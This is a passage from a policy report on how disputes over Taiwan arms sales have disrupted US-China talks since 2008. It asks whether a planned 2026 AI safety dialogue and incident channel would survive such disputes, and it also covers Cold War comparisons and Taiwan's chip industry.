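Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, lists the visits and talks affected. General Xu Caihou, one of the PLA's most senior officers, put off a visit to the United States, and a planned trip to China by General George Casey, the US Army's chief of staff, was called off. Beijing also suspended working-level talks on Chinese military power and postponed a dialogue on non-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Long-Delayed Arms Sales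 to Taiwan Announced* adds that China cancelled humanitarian exchanges and closed its ports to American warships.

China had also refused to hold an annual meeting on maritime safety after arms sale notifications in the autumn of 2007. That Thanksgiving, it turned an American aircraft carrier away from Hong Kong, where the crew had planned family reunions. It also turned away two minesweepers trying to refuel there before a storm.

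The 2008 suspension was only partial. In January 2009 the two navies coordinated anti-piracy operations off Somalia. David Sedney of the Pentagon had gone to Beijing the previous December and failed to restart the military exchanges. He returned in late February for a formal round of defense policy talks, which he called the best he had experienced. About a week later Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea, so resuming talks did not make behaviour at sea safer. Casey finally made his visit in August 2009 and Xu made his in October.

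Obama's first large arms package for Taiwan, worth $6.4 billion, followed on 29 January 2010. Bayron (2010) reported in *China Suspends Military Exchanges with US* that Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei summoned the American ambassador the next day. In a protest published by China Daily (2010), the Chinese military accused Washington of violating the 1982 communiqué on reducing arms sales.

Beijing announced that it would postpone some military exchanges and a set of vice-ministerial meetings on security, arms control and non-proliferation. It also threatened sanctions on the companies that made the weapons. The National's *Taiwan deal may sour China's ties with US* quotes the Foreign Ministry as adding that cooperation on "key international and regional issues" would "inevitably be affected".

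The practical effect was smaller than the announcement suggested. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg had to postpone meetings in Beijing from February to early March. The PLA declined to take part in some conferences and student visits, and in June it declined to host Gates. But the senior American officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, said in February that he knew of no ongoing military activity that China had called off. An American aircraft carrier visited Hong Kong that month. In April American and Chinese officials met in Beijing to discuss missing American military personnel, and in May the two countries held their annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

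The Carnegie Endowment (2010) had expected the cancellation of the vice-ministerial talks and thought China's conduct on North Korea and Iran would be a more important test. China's leader, Hu Jintao, attended Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington that April, and in June China voted for new UN sanctions on Iran. Beijing therefore held back from its most serious threats, at least where it had its own interests to protect.

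By September 2010 the PLA wanted to resume all exchanges. A maritime safety meeting took place in October, and Gates visited Beijing in January 2011, a week before Hu's state visit to Washington. After another arms sale in September 2011, the PLA postponed an anti-piracy drill, a medical exercise, a visit by the American commander in the Pacific and a tour by the US Army Band. Senior defense talks still took place that December, and the two navies held the drill a year after the sale.

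### Pelosi's visit and the eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. She was the most senior American politician to visit in 25 years. The PLA began large exercises around the island, and on 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

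China cancelled three sets of military meetings:

- talks between theater commanders, who lead each side's forces in the region;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks;
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deal with safety at sea and in the air.

It suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation:

- the return of illegal immigrants;
- legal assistance in criminal cases;
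- work against transnational crime;
- work against narcotics;
- talks on climate change.

The 2022 list covered much more than the earlier suspensions, which had mostly affected military and security talks. The trigger was also different. A president decides whether to approve an arms sale, but Biden could not order the Speaker of the House to cancel her trip, and he had said publicly that the military thought it was a bad idea. Beijing still held the whole American government responsible. An administration therefore cannot protect its talks with China just by controlling its own decisions on Taiwan.

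The climate talks are the strongest evidence against the idea that a common danger will keep two rivals talking. China and the United States emit more greenhouse gases than any other countries, and both suffer from a warmer climate, but Beijing still stopped the talks. It may even have had more reason to stop them because the Biden administration obviously wanted progress on climate.

Kerry kept up informal exchanges in private with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, but said that formal talks could resume only if Biden and Xi decided on it, according to E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. The two presidents met in Bali on 14 November 2022, a little over three months into the freeze. Within days Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks had restarted at the UN climate conference in Egypt, and Xie called them "very constructive", according to AFP's *China's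 climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

The military meetings took much longer to resume. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. China's defense minister, who was under US sanctions, then refused to meet his American counterpart while the sanctions remained. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to restore the military channels and to work together again on narcotics. Officials held defense policy talks in January 2024 and a maritime safety meeting in April. The theater commanders spoke in September, 25 months after Beijing cancelled their talks.

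Pelosi's visit explains only part of the 25-month delay. By early 2023 the two governments had several other reasons not to meet, and some of the delay came from Washington. The halt began as a deliberate attempt to tie the talks to Taiwan, but it had become part of a generally bad relationship, and even an apology over Taiwan might not have been enough to restart them.

### The arms control talks of 2024

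American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in November 2023, and Washington proposed a second round. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, said that Beijing had decided to hold off. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) records that he blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan for spoiling the political atmosphere. He said that China would keep communicating on arms control, but that the United States first had to respect China's "core interests".

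Five days earlier, China had announced measures against six American military companies and five executives over the same sales. Lin defended the measures in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The US State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race.

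These sales were small by past standards. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages of electronics, aircraft parts, drones and loitering munitions, approved between December 2023 and June 2024. Together they were worth just over $1 billion, about a sixth of the 2008 or the 2010 package. Congress had also provided $2 billion to finance Taiwanese arms purchases, which may have mattered more to Beijing than any single sale. Either way, the price of a package does not reliably predict how China will respond.

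Taiwan may not have been the only reason. Lin made his announcement a month after the last of the sales, when asked about American complaints that China was avoiding a second round. Beijing had also been reluctant to discuss its nuclear weapons for many years. The two countries' leaders agreed on nuclear talks in 2006, but Kan records that the PLA did not follow up. In 2010 it declined a briefing on American nuclear policy, and in 2011 it promised only to "study" a proposal for regular strategic talks. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and may see more benefit in secrecy. The arms sales could have given it an acceptable public reason to end talks it had never much wanted.

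In November 2024, four months after Lin's announcement, Biden and Xi issued their statement on AI and nuclear weapons. The leaders could evidently still agree on a nuclear subject while their specialists were not meeting. But the statement committed Beijing to much less than regular consultations would have, and no second round of consultations had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

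### What stopped and what continued

The times below run from the American action or the Chinese announcement to the first comparable meeting.

| Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Time until resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales, October 2008 | Senior military visits, some defense talks, port calls, non-proliferation talks | Anti-piracy coordination | 5 months for defense policy talks; about a year for Xu's visit |
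| Arms sales, January 2010 | Some military exchanges; vice-ministerial security meetings | A carrier visit to Hong Kong; talks on missing personnel; the Strategic and Economic Dialogue | About a month for Steinberg's meetings; 8 months for the maritime safety meeting; 11 for Gates's visit |
| Arms sales, September 2011 | A commander's visit, two exercises, a band tour | Senior defense talks in December | 9 months for a visit by the Pacific commander; a year for the anti-piracy drill |
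| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Three sets of military meetings; five kinds of civilian cooperation | Informal climate contacts; financial talks; the leaders' meeting in Bali | 3 months for climate; 17 to 25 months for the military meetings |
| Arms sales, announced as the reason in July 2024 | A new round of arms control and non-proliferation consultations | Military talks restored earlier that year; leaders' meetings | No new round by January 2025 |

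A table of suspensions omits the occasions when Beijing responded in other ways, so it makes suspension look more automatic than it is. In August 2019 the first Trump administration approved the sale of 66 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for about $8 billion, more than either the 2008 or the 2010 package. China threatened to sanction the companies involved, but it wanted relief from American tariffs, so it continued trade talks with Washington and signed an agreement in January 2020.

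### Which talks are likely to survive

The best predictor of whether a dispute over Taiwan will stop other talks seems to be which government wants those talks more. Beijing left trade and finance off its 2022 list of cancelled and suspended talks, although cancelling them would have sent a strong message. Three weeks later, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in the United States. Without it, many of those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges, so Beijing had a strong reason to keep those talks separate from Taiwan.

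At least one subject was a clear exception. The United States had asked for years for information about soldiers missing from the Korean War, and the PLA continued to discuss them in the spring of 2010. Perhaps suspending these talks would have been too minor a punishment to be useful, or Beijing did not want to be seen using the dead for leverage.

The rank of the participants also matters. Visits by generals and deputy ministers are attractive to cancel because doing so makes the news. Meetings between the presidents have mostly gone ahead, and they have often ended the suspensions. Climate talks resumed after the Bali meeting, and military channels reopened after the California summit. Lower officials, such as Kerry and Xie in 2022, may have good reasons to resume talks but lack the authority to do so. Beijing's reported threat to call off the September 2026 summit is therefore more worrying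 than another cancelled meeting of officials would have been, because losing the summit would also remove the usual way of ending a freeze.

Quiet talks may have some advantage over public ones, since a government gets little credit for cancelling a meeting that nobody knows about. Kerry and Xie kept talking informally throughout the climate freeze. In May 2023, while the three military channels were still closed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Vienna and disclosed the meeting only afterwards. However, the evidence that secrecy helps is weak, because other secret talks could have broken down without anyone hearing of it.

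Disputes over Taiwan can stop even practical, technical talks. Beijing cancelled talks on how to prevent collisions between ships and aircraft in 2007 and again in 2022. Rules already in force survive disputes better than meetings do. Brookings notes that Beijing and Taipei have had no official dialogue since 2016, but that their agreements on crime, transport and food safety still stand. Officials can keep applying an agreed procedure without a public meeting, though they may apply it badly. Brookings wants both sides to carry out those agreements more effectively.

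On this evidence, the AI incident channel looks vulnerable to a dispute over Taiwan, because Washington proposed it and the two governments still need to meet to build it. It would be safer once technical staff had a written procedure they could follow without new political approval. Xi's proposal for cooperation on keeping AI under human control also helps, because Beijing would put its own initiative at risk by ending the talks. Neither would guarantee that the channel stayed open, but both would make it harder to close.

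### What the Soviet cases add

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes kept talking through worse provocations than an arms sale. On 8 May 1972 Nixon announced that American forces were mining Haiphong, the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. American bombs had already damaged Soviet merchant ships there. Nixon was due in Moscow two weeks later, and he and Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders might well cancel the visit. The Soviet leaders protested about the mining but still received him.

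On 26 May Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One was a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

Brezhnev had strong reasons to go ahead with the summit. The agreements recognised the Soviet Union as the nuclear equal of the United States. The West German parliament was about to vote on treaties that accepted the postwar borders in Europe, and a crisis with Washington could have put those treaties at risk. Nixon had visited Beijing that February, so cancelling the summit might have pushed the Americans closer to China. Some Soviet leaders wanted to make a stand over Vietnam, but Brezhnev judged that his country would lose more than North Vietnam would gain.

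The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the same visit. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and several had collided. The agreement set rules for manoeuvring near one another, banned simulated attacks, and provided for regular reviews between the navies. Naval officers ran these reviews with little publicity and continued them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

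The maritime safety agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998 never worked as well as the Soviet-American one. Kan describes it as an agreement to hold meetings, with no rules for communicating in a crisis. The two sides also wanted different things from it. Soviet and American ships followed each other across the world's oceans, so keeping to the rules made both crews safer. But most of the dangerous encounters with China happened near the Chinese coast, during American surveillance that the PLA wanted to stop, and safer encounters would have made that surveillance easier to continue. In 2010 PLA officers told the Americans that any collision would be the fault of the United States.

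AI is closer to the Soviet case in this respect. Either government might one day need the other to warn it about a runaway AI agent, so the two have a more equal interest in a channel for reporting incidents than they have had in safety at sea.

SALT II is a less encouraging example. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, and Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December. In response, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments still kept broadly to its limits until the United States exceeded one of them in 1986. Even without ratification, each side saw some benefit in restraint as long as the other showed it.

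Crises sometimes disrupted US talks with Moscow too. President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce the first negotiations on strategic arms in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. He called off the announcement, and the negotiations did not begin until November 1969. That 15-month delay is within the range of the Chinese suspensions after 2022.

All these comparisons are seriously limited because Taiwan means more to Beijing than Vietnam did to Moscow. North Vietnam was a distant ally, and Soviet leaders could accept American attacks on it without giving up any claim to their own territory. Beijing has told its people for decades that unification with Taiwan is a national duty. A Chinese leader who ignored a major American step on Taiwan would risk more at home than Brezhnev did in 1972.

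The mining of Haiphong was also a single decision in a war that Nixon was trying to leave, whereas the United States expects, under the Taiwan Relations Act, to keep selling arms to Taiwan for as long as the island needs them. Even if Beijing lets one sale pass to protect a dialogue it values, it will face the same choice at the next one.

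## Whether Taiwan could become the price of AI cooperation

Beijing suspended talks in 2008, 2010 and 2022 after Americans acted in support of Taiwan. In 2026 Washington held back, with President Trump leaving a $14 billion arms package for the island pending all year. During that time he met Xi three times and the two governments announced their AI dialogue. The AI talks might therefore survive because Washington makes concessions on Taiwan. No public source documents such a trade, but both governments have incentives that could gradually lead to one.

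### The two arms packages

The Trump administration announced the first package, worth $11.1 billion, in December 2025. It was the largest American arms sale to Taiwan up to then. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine fixe une « ligne rouge » aux États-Unis avant le sommet* (2026) lists HIMARS rocket launchers, Javelin anti-tank missiles, howitzers and loitering munitions among the weapons in the package.

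The timing surprised Chinese officials, because Trump and Xi had recently met on good terms in Busan, South Korea. According to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for American military restraint, they saw the sale as a provocative reversal. The PLA held extensive drills around Taiwan soon after. But the US-China trade truce survived, and Xi still received Trump in Beijing in May.

The second package, worth about $14 billion, centers on air defense. It includes Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the NASAMS missile system and a command system to connect radars with launchers. Taiwan wants these for "T-Dome", its planned layered defense against aircraft and missiles.

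Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk explain in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that Congress gave this package only informal clearance in January 2026. News reports often call this approval, but the White House must still formally notify Congress, which gives members a period to object, before the two governments can sign a contract. By withholding that notice, a president can delay a sale indefinitely without refusing it. Glaser and Munk count this as the fourth major disruption in 21 years and say that fear of losing Beijing's cooperation was often behind the earlier ones.

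In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the US$14 billion arms package for Taiwan was under review and not frozen. Taiwan's envoy in Washington thought it would go ahead, according to Dang's *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump* (2026). In August, Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expected Trump to send it to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026).

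*Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update*, by George Mason University researchers who track US arms sales to Taiwan (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026), records that Congress received no new notification in October. At the end of November, World Journal's *龐培歐籲川普放行對台軍售* (2026) reported that Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in Trump's first term, was still urging him to release the weapons. By 4 December, there was no public sign that Trump had done so.

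Approval of the arms package before the Miami summit looks unlikely. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Fakti.bg's *Expert* after the Shenzhen meeting, expected no announcement for at least another month. Officials in Taipei have said the package might be delayed until 2027, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*.

### What the two presidents said

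At the end of the Beijing summit in May, Trump told Fox News that he was holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip". He said approval "depends on China" (Singleton, 2026, *Trump plays a dangerous game, bargaining with Taiwan’s defense*). He had discussed the arms sales with Xi "in great detail", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*, and he advised Taiwan to "cool it a little bit". Xi had told him that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

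Glaser and Munk think Trump's remarks conflict with the spirit of the Six Assurances, though he may have kept to the letter because the wording on consultation is narrow. Still, it is hard to describe an arms sale as dependent on China without giving China some say in it.

The threat to cancel the September summit became public on 12 September. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) carried Kyodo's report that Beijing had told Washington it would call off the meeting if the United States approved new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. Kyodo cited several unnamed sources familiar with the relationship, so it is unclear how formal the warning was or who delivered it. The United States did not approve any new sales before the summit, and Xi attended.

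At the White House on 24 September, Xi pressed Trump to oppose Taiwan's independence, but Trump did not adopt the phrase. Newtalk's *美中峰會後台海軍售受關注* (2026) reports that Trump said little about Taiwan afterwards, except that Xi knew his position. Trump's ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that policy on Taiwan, including arms sales, had not changed. But according to Finley (2026), in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, Perdue also said that the two presidents were still discussing future sales, and that Trump had once asked Xi whether he would like to buy American weapons himself. Perdue meant to show that Trump treats the sales as routine, but presidents do not routinely discuss an arms sale with the government it is meant to deter.

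In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to the Chinese account quoted in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The word "keep" could mean that Xi was satisfied with the pause, but it is weak evidence because the English version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) omits it.

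The Chinese account of that meeting covered both AI safety and Taiwan but did not make one depend on the other. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that Beijing also reported that Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence", and that the White House had not published its own account. Neither side has disclosed anything Trump may have said to Xi about the arms package.

### The Iran war as an explanation

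The administration has another explanation for the pause. Pentagon officials said they were holding the sale because of the war with Iran, according to The Washington Times' *The long shadow of delay* (2026). The United States and Israel began that war at the end of February. Such a war uses up Patriot interceptors, among other weapons, and factories can make only a limited number each year. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, has accepted that Washington must take the Middle East into account.

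The war cannot be the whole explanation. Congress had cleared the package in January, before the fighting began, and by 4 March NPR (2026) was reporting a delay as Trump prepared to visit China. A wait of a few weeks is not unusual, so the dates alone are weak evidence. But notifying Congress does not reduce American missile stocks, and delivery can come years after approval. The first Trump administration approved Taiwan's F-16 fighters in 2019, and the first two arrived in October 2026. A shortage of interceptors would more easily justify delivering them late, or filling American orders first, than not notifying Congress.

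The paperwork delay still harms Taiwan. Newtalk's *美智庫警告對台軍售延宕* (2026), which summarises Glaser and Munk's article, says that Taiwan can lose its place in the production queue if a notification is late, which can delay deliveries by more than a year.

A shortage also doesn't easily explain Trump's own words. If low stocks were the only problem, approval would depend on American factories and the course of the war. Both the shortage and Trump's diplomacy may be behind the delay, with the war giving him a respectable reason for it.

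### Testing the argument about leverage

The worry about AI and Taiwan can be set out in three steps:

1. Beijing values American restraint on Taiwan more than it values talks on AI.
2. Washington wants the talks.
3. The talks therefore give Beijing leverage over American policy on Taiwan.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Beijing gave up talks on collisions at sea and on climate change to protest American dealings with Taiwan. After the Shenzhen meeting, Zhang Han, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that handling the island properly was a condition for stable relations, according to Fakti.bg's *China*. No Chinese official has said anything comparable about AI. Beijing wants something from the dialogue, since Xi proposed cooperation on human control, but it would probably give up the dialogue before its position on Taiwan.

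This premise doesn't settle who has the leverage. If Beijing badly wants restraint, Washington could demand a lot in return, which seems to be what Trump meant by a negotiating chip. The outcome depends on what each government would lose if they failed to agree. Beijing would lose a dialogue that was largely Washington's idea and face another arms sale dispute, as it has many times before. Washington would also lose the dialogue, but it could at least go ahead with the sale.

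To use the delayed weapons as a bargaining chip, Trump must also be able to promise Beijing that they will not go to Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act and Congress make that promise hard to keep. So far, Trump has not announced any Chinese concession in return for the delay.

The second premise is only partly true. Bessent proposed the incident channel and has argued publicly for the dialogue. But Trump has worried that guardrails could make the United States lose its lead, and Kratsios wants to keep the arrangement small. The administration has more obvious reasons than AI to protect the summits. Ng reports that they have produced a framework for lowering tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Trump also wants China to buy more from American farmers. AI talks alone would probably not persuade him to hold back $14 billion in weapons for Taiwan.

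Whether the conclusion follows depends on how Washington judges Chinese threats. The September warning may have worked, or Trump may never have intended to approve the package before the summit. He had already been holding it for months, so waiting a little longer had no new downside for him. McCaul's August prediction is slight evidence that approval was near, but the decision was Trump's.

Beijing might also have been bluffing. United Daily News' *川習會前 美學者籲先批准小規模對台軍售* (2026) reports Glaser and Munk's view that Chinese retaliation for a new sale would be limited and temporary, because Beijing wants to preserve the trade truce and because its response to the December 2025 package soon passed. The 2019 F-16 sale, which did not stop that year's trade talks, supports their view. But a cancelled state visit six weeks before the midterm elections would have embarrassed Trump more than drills or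 sanctions on arms companies did. Trump did not approve the sale, so it is unknown how Beijing would have responded.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump. Washington can evidently take some steps that Beijing dislikes just before a summit without losing the meeting. Even so, Trump was cautious about chips as well. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him as saying, when asked about disagreements over pressing China, that he would not want to insult the country just before arriving. If that was his attitude to tighter chip limits, he would probably also consider the summit calendar when deciding on arms for Taiwan.

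### Whether the delay has anything to do with AI

The published explanations for the delay concern the Iran war, trade and the summits. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reports Trump's bargaining-chip remark in the context of efforts to ease trade tensions. Glaser and Munk write of a wish to accommodate Xi or gain bargaining leverage, but they do not name AI as the goal.

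The closest connection between Taiwan and the AI talks is in Kyodo's report on Beijing's September threat to cancel the summit. As 24 Chasa's *Китай ще отмени срещата на Тръмп и Си Дзинпин* (2026) retells it, the sources expected a framework for dialogue on AI safety to be one of the summit's main topics, alongside tariffs and the Iran war. Cancelling the summit would therefore have meant losing the AI talks planned for it, which is a much weaker claim than that Washington delayed the arms to obtain them.

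The timing also makes it unlikely that AI originally caused the delay. The delay was already in the news in early March, more than four months before Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks. AI could still have become an additional reason to keep waiting.

The AI dialogue may still have benefited from Trump's delay in approving the arms. The two governments announced the dialogue straight after the September summit, and they probably would not have done so then if Trump had approved the arms and Xi had stayed at home. Officials who want the dialogue to progress in Miami now have a reason to advise Trump to wait again. The dialogue could therefore come to depend on the pause without anyone negotiating such an arrangement, and neither government would have to admit to it.

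### Taipei, Congress and the argument over deterrence

Taiwan's government has avoided criticising Trump. A week after the May summit, it said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). In late September the defense minister, Wellington Koo, said American arms sales were unchanged (ABC News, 2026, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*). In November Chen told reporters that the timing was "very much up to" Trump and the approval perhaps "just a matter of time", but that Taiwan's need was urgent.

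Some of this confidence is probably tactical, because Taiwan's government cannot risk a quarrel with its main arms supplier and has to persuade its own legislature to pay for the arms. Opposition parties control the legislature and have already cut a special defense budget. Glaser and Munk warn that each month of delay strengthens the argument that American supplies are unreliable.

Members of both parties in Washington have objected to the delay. Before the May summit, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Trump that American support for Taiwan "is not up for negotiation". In September, four Republicans urged the administration to release more than $15 billion in stalled security assistance, including the $14 billion package. But only the administration can send Congress the notification. Congress can hold hearings, add reporting requirements to the annual defense bill, or pass the PORCUPINE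 Act, which is meant to speed up sales to Taiwan and was still awaiting a House vote in November. The Democrats won both houses in the midterms, but Chen did not expect the result to affect the timing.

Advocates of stronger deterrence want Trump to approve the package soon. Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, agrees with Trump that a war over Taiwan must be avoided, but thinks withholding weapons makes one more likely. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that the pause emboldens Beijing. The Center for American Progress, usually well to the left of Singleton's organisation, also objects to the freeze, which it considers a gift to Xi. Glaser and Munk add that allies such as Japan and South Korea may begin to doubt American commitments to them.

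Advocates of restraint worry more about provoking Beijing. Responsible Statecraft called the timing of the December 2025 sale counterproductive because the sale followed a successful meeting with Xi and included long-range missiles. The magazine considered the Chinese drills that followed largely unjustified but predictable. On this view, the delay is worth supporting because it lowers the risk of war, even if there were no AI dialogue to protect.

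The two camps disagree about how Beijing interprets a pause in arms sales. One expects Chinese leaders to take it as reassurance, which would give them less reason to prepare for war, while the other expects them to conclude that pressure works and apply more. The events of 2026 can be read either way. Beijing relied less on displays of force that year, which fits the case for restraint, but Chinese patrols around Taiwan continued daily. The friendly summits may also explain the calmer behaviour better than the pause does.

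### Why an agreement based on the pause might not last

Suppose Trump let Xi understand, without writing anything down, that the arms package would wait as long as the AI talks were going well. Beijing might see this as a promise, while American officials saw it as a courtesy Trump could withdraw. Even a written text might not prevent the misunderstanding, since the two governments have argued for decades about what the 1982 communiqué required the United States to do about arms sales to Taiwan.

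The sale would then probably resume eventually, because Taiwan still needs the weapons, American law still provides for selling them, and Congress still supports the sales. Ronan Fu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, told CNA that the sales might restart next year in separate blocks but would add up to roughly the same amount. Glaser and Munk expect that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. If Chinese leaders believed they had cooperated on AI in exchange for the pause, they would have an extra grievance, and withdrawing that cooperation would be an obvious way to express it.

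A change of president could have the same effect. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." He leaves office in January 2029, and nothing he has said to Xi in private would bind his successor. A new president could release the delayed weapons in the first few months, perhaps to show that American policy was firm again. By then, engineers and officials on both sides would have spent two years building an incident channel whose survival depended on a personal understanding between Trump and Xi.

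Beijing could also increase its demands. There is nearly always another summit that an arms sale to Taiwan could disrupt, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reported in September that analysts expected the year's two remaining meetings to be a reason to delay the sale further. Glaser and Munk fear that Beijing will come to expect something in return for every future approval. The more American agencies relied on the channel, the more they would lose if Beijing closed it, so a useful channel would give Beijing more leverage than a symbolic one.

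The talks might also lose support in the United States. Many members of Congress would accept a warning system for AI accidents on its merits, but they would be much less likely to defend it if they thought Taiwan had given up its missile defenses in exchange for it.

Glaser and Munk recommend first notifying Congress of a small part of the package, then handling each Taiwanese request as it arrives instead of bundling requests into large packages. This would give Beijing less of an excuse for a strong reaction. The advice is sensible, but it might not protect the AI talks, because the sales that China blamed for ending the arms control consultations in 2024 were small and approved separately over seven months.

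Approving some of the weapons before the incident channel is working might help more. Beijing could walk out in response, but Washington would lose less than if it had already relied on the channel for several years. If Beijing stayed, it would have joined knowing that the sales would continue, and neither government could later claim that the pause had been part of the agreement.

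## Taiwan's chip industry as a reason for restraint and for war

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Many people believe this protects the island, because a war would cut off chips that much of the world needs. Others argue that it now endangers the island. American rules keep the best of those chips from China, so Beijing might see an advantage in nobody having them.

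### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, designs its processors but doesn't manufacture them. Its engineers use software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. They send the pattern to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

The foundry builds the chips on a thin disc of silicon, or wafer. Machines project part of the pattern onto the wafer with light, etch it, add material, and repeat this for dozens of layers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Some chips on every wafer are faulty. Taiwanese factories, or fabs, are valuable partly because a high share of their chips work, which lowers the cost of each one. The industry labels each generation of the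 process in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip.

An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it. South Korean companies make most of this "high-bandwidth memory", so it depends less on Taiwan than the processor does. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) describes a shortage of such packaging as one of the biggest constraints on AI chip production.

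Taiwan's fabs depend on imported materials and fuel. Chinese companies supply nearly all the gallium and germanium that chipmakers use, and the Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Fabs also need helium, and Qatar produced 34% of the world's supply until the war with Iran halted production there. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut down the fabs without damaging them.

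### What Arizona can replace

TSMC's main plants for advanced chips outside Taiwan are in Arizona. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that the first plant was increasing its output of 4nm chips and contributing to profits. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second late in 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and was preparing the site for a fourth.

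The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that TSMC's second Arizona plant should begin mass-producing 3nm chips in the second half of 2027, a year earlier than planned, and that TSMC began mass-producing 2nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025. Arizona will therefore still be at least one generation behind Taiwan when the plant opens.

Packaging is another gap. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) pointed out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that even chips made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging before customers could use them. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona.

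In July TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, enough for at least four more fabs, but gave no construction timetable. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which draws on Taiwan's Commercial Times, says plants outside Taiwan could have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. The United States could have about 30% of the capacity for 2nm and newer chips by 2030. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, and Taiwan has called a 40% shift of capacity "impossible". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

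### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to factories in Taiwan. Under it, Washington claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Advanced fabs use American equipment and software, so TSMC can't simply sell China a chip that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell there.

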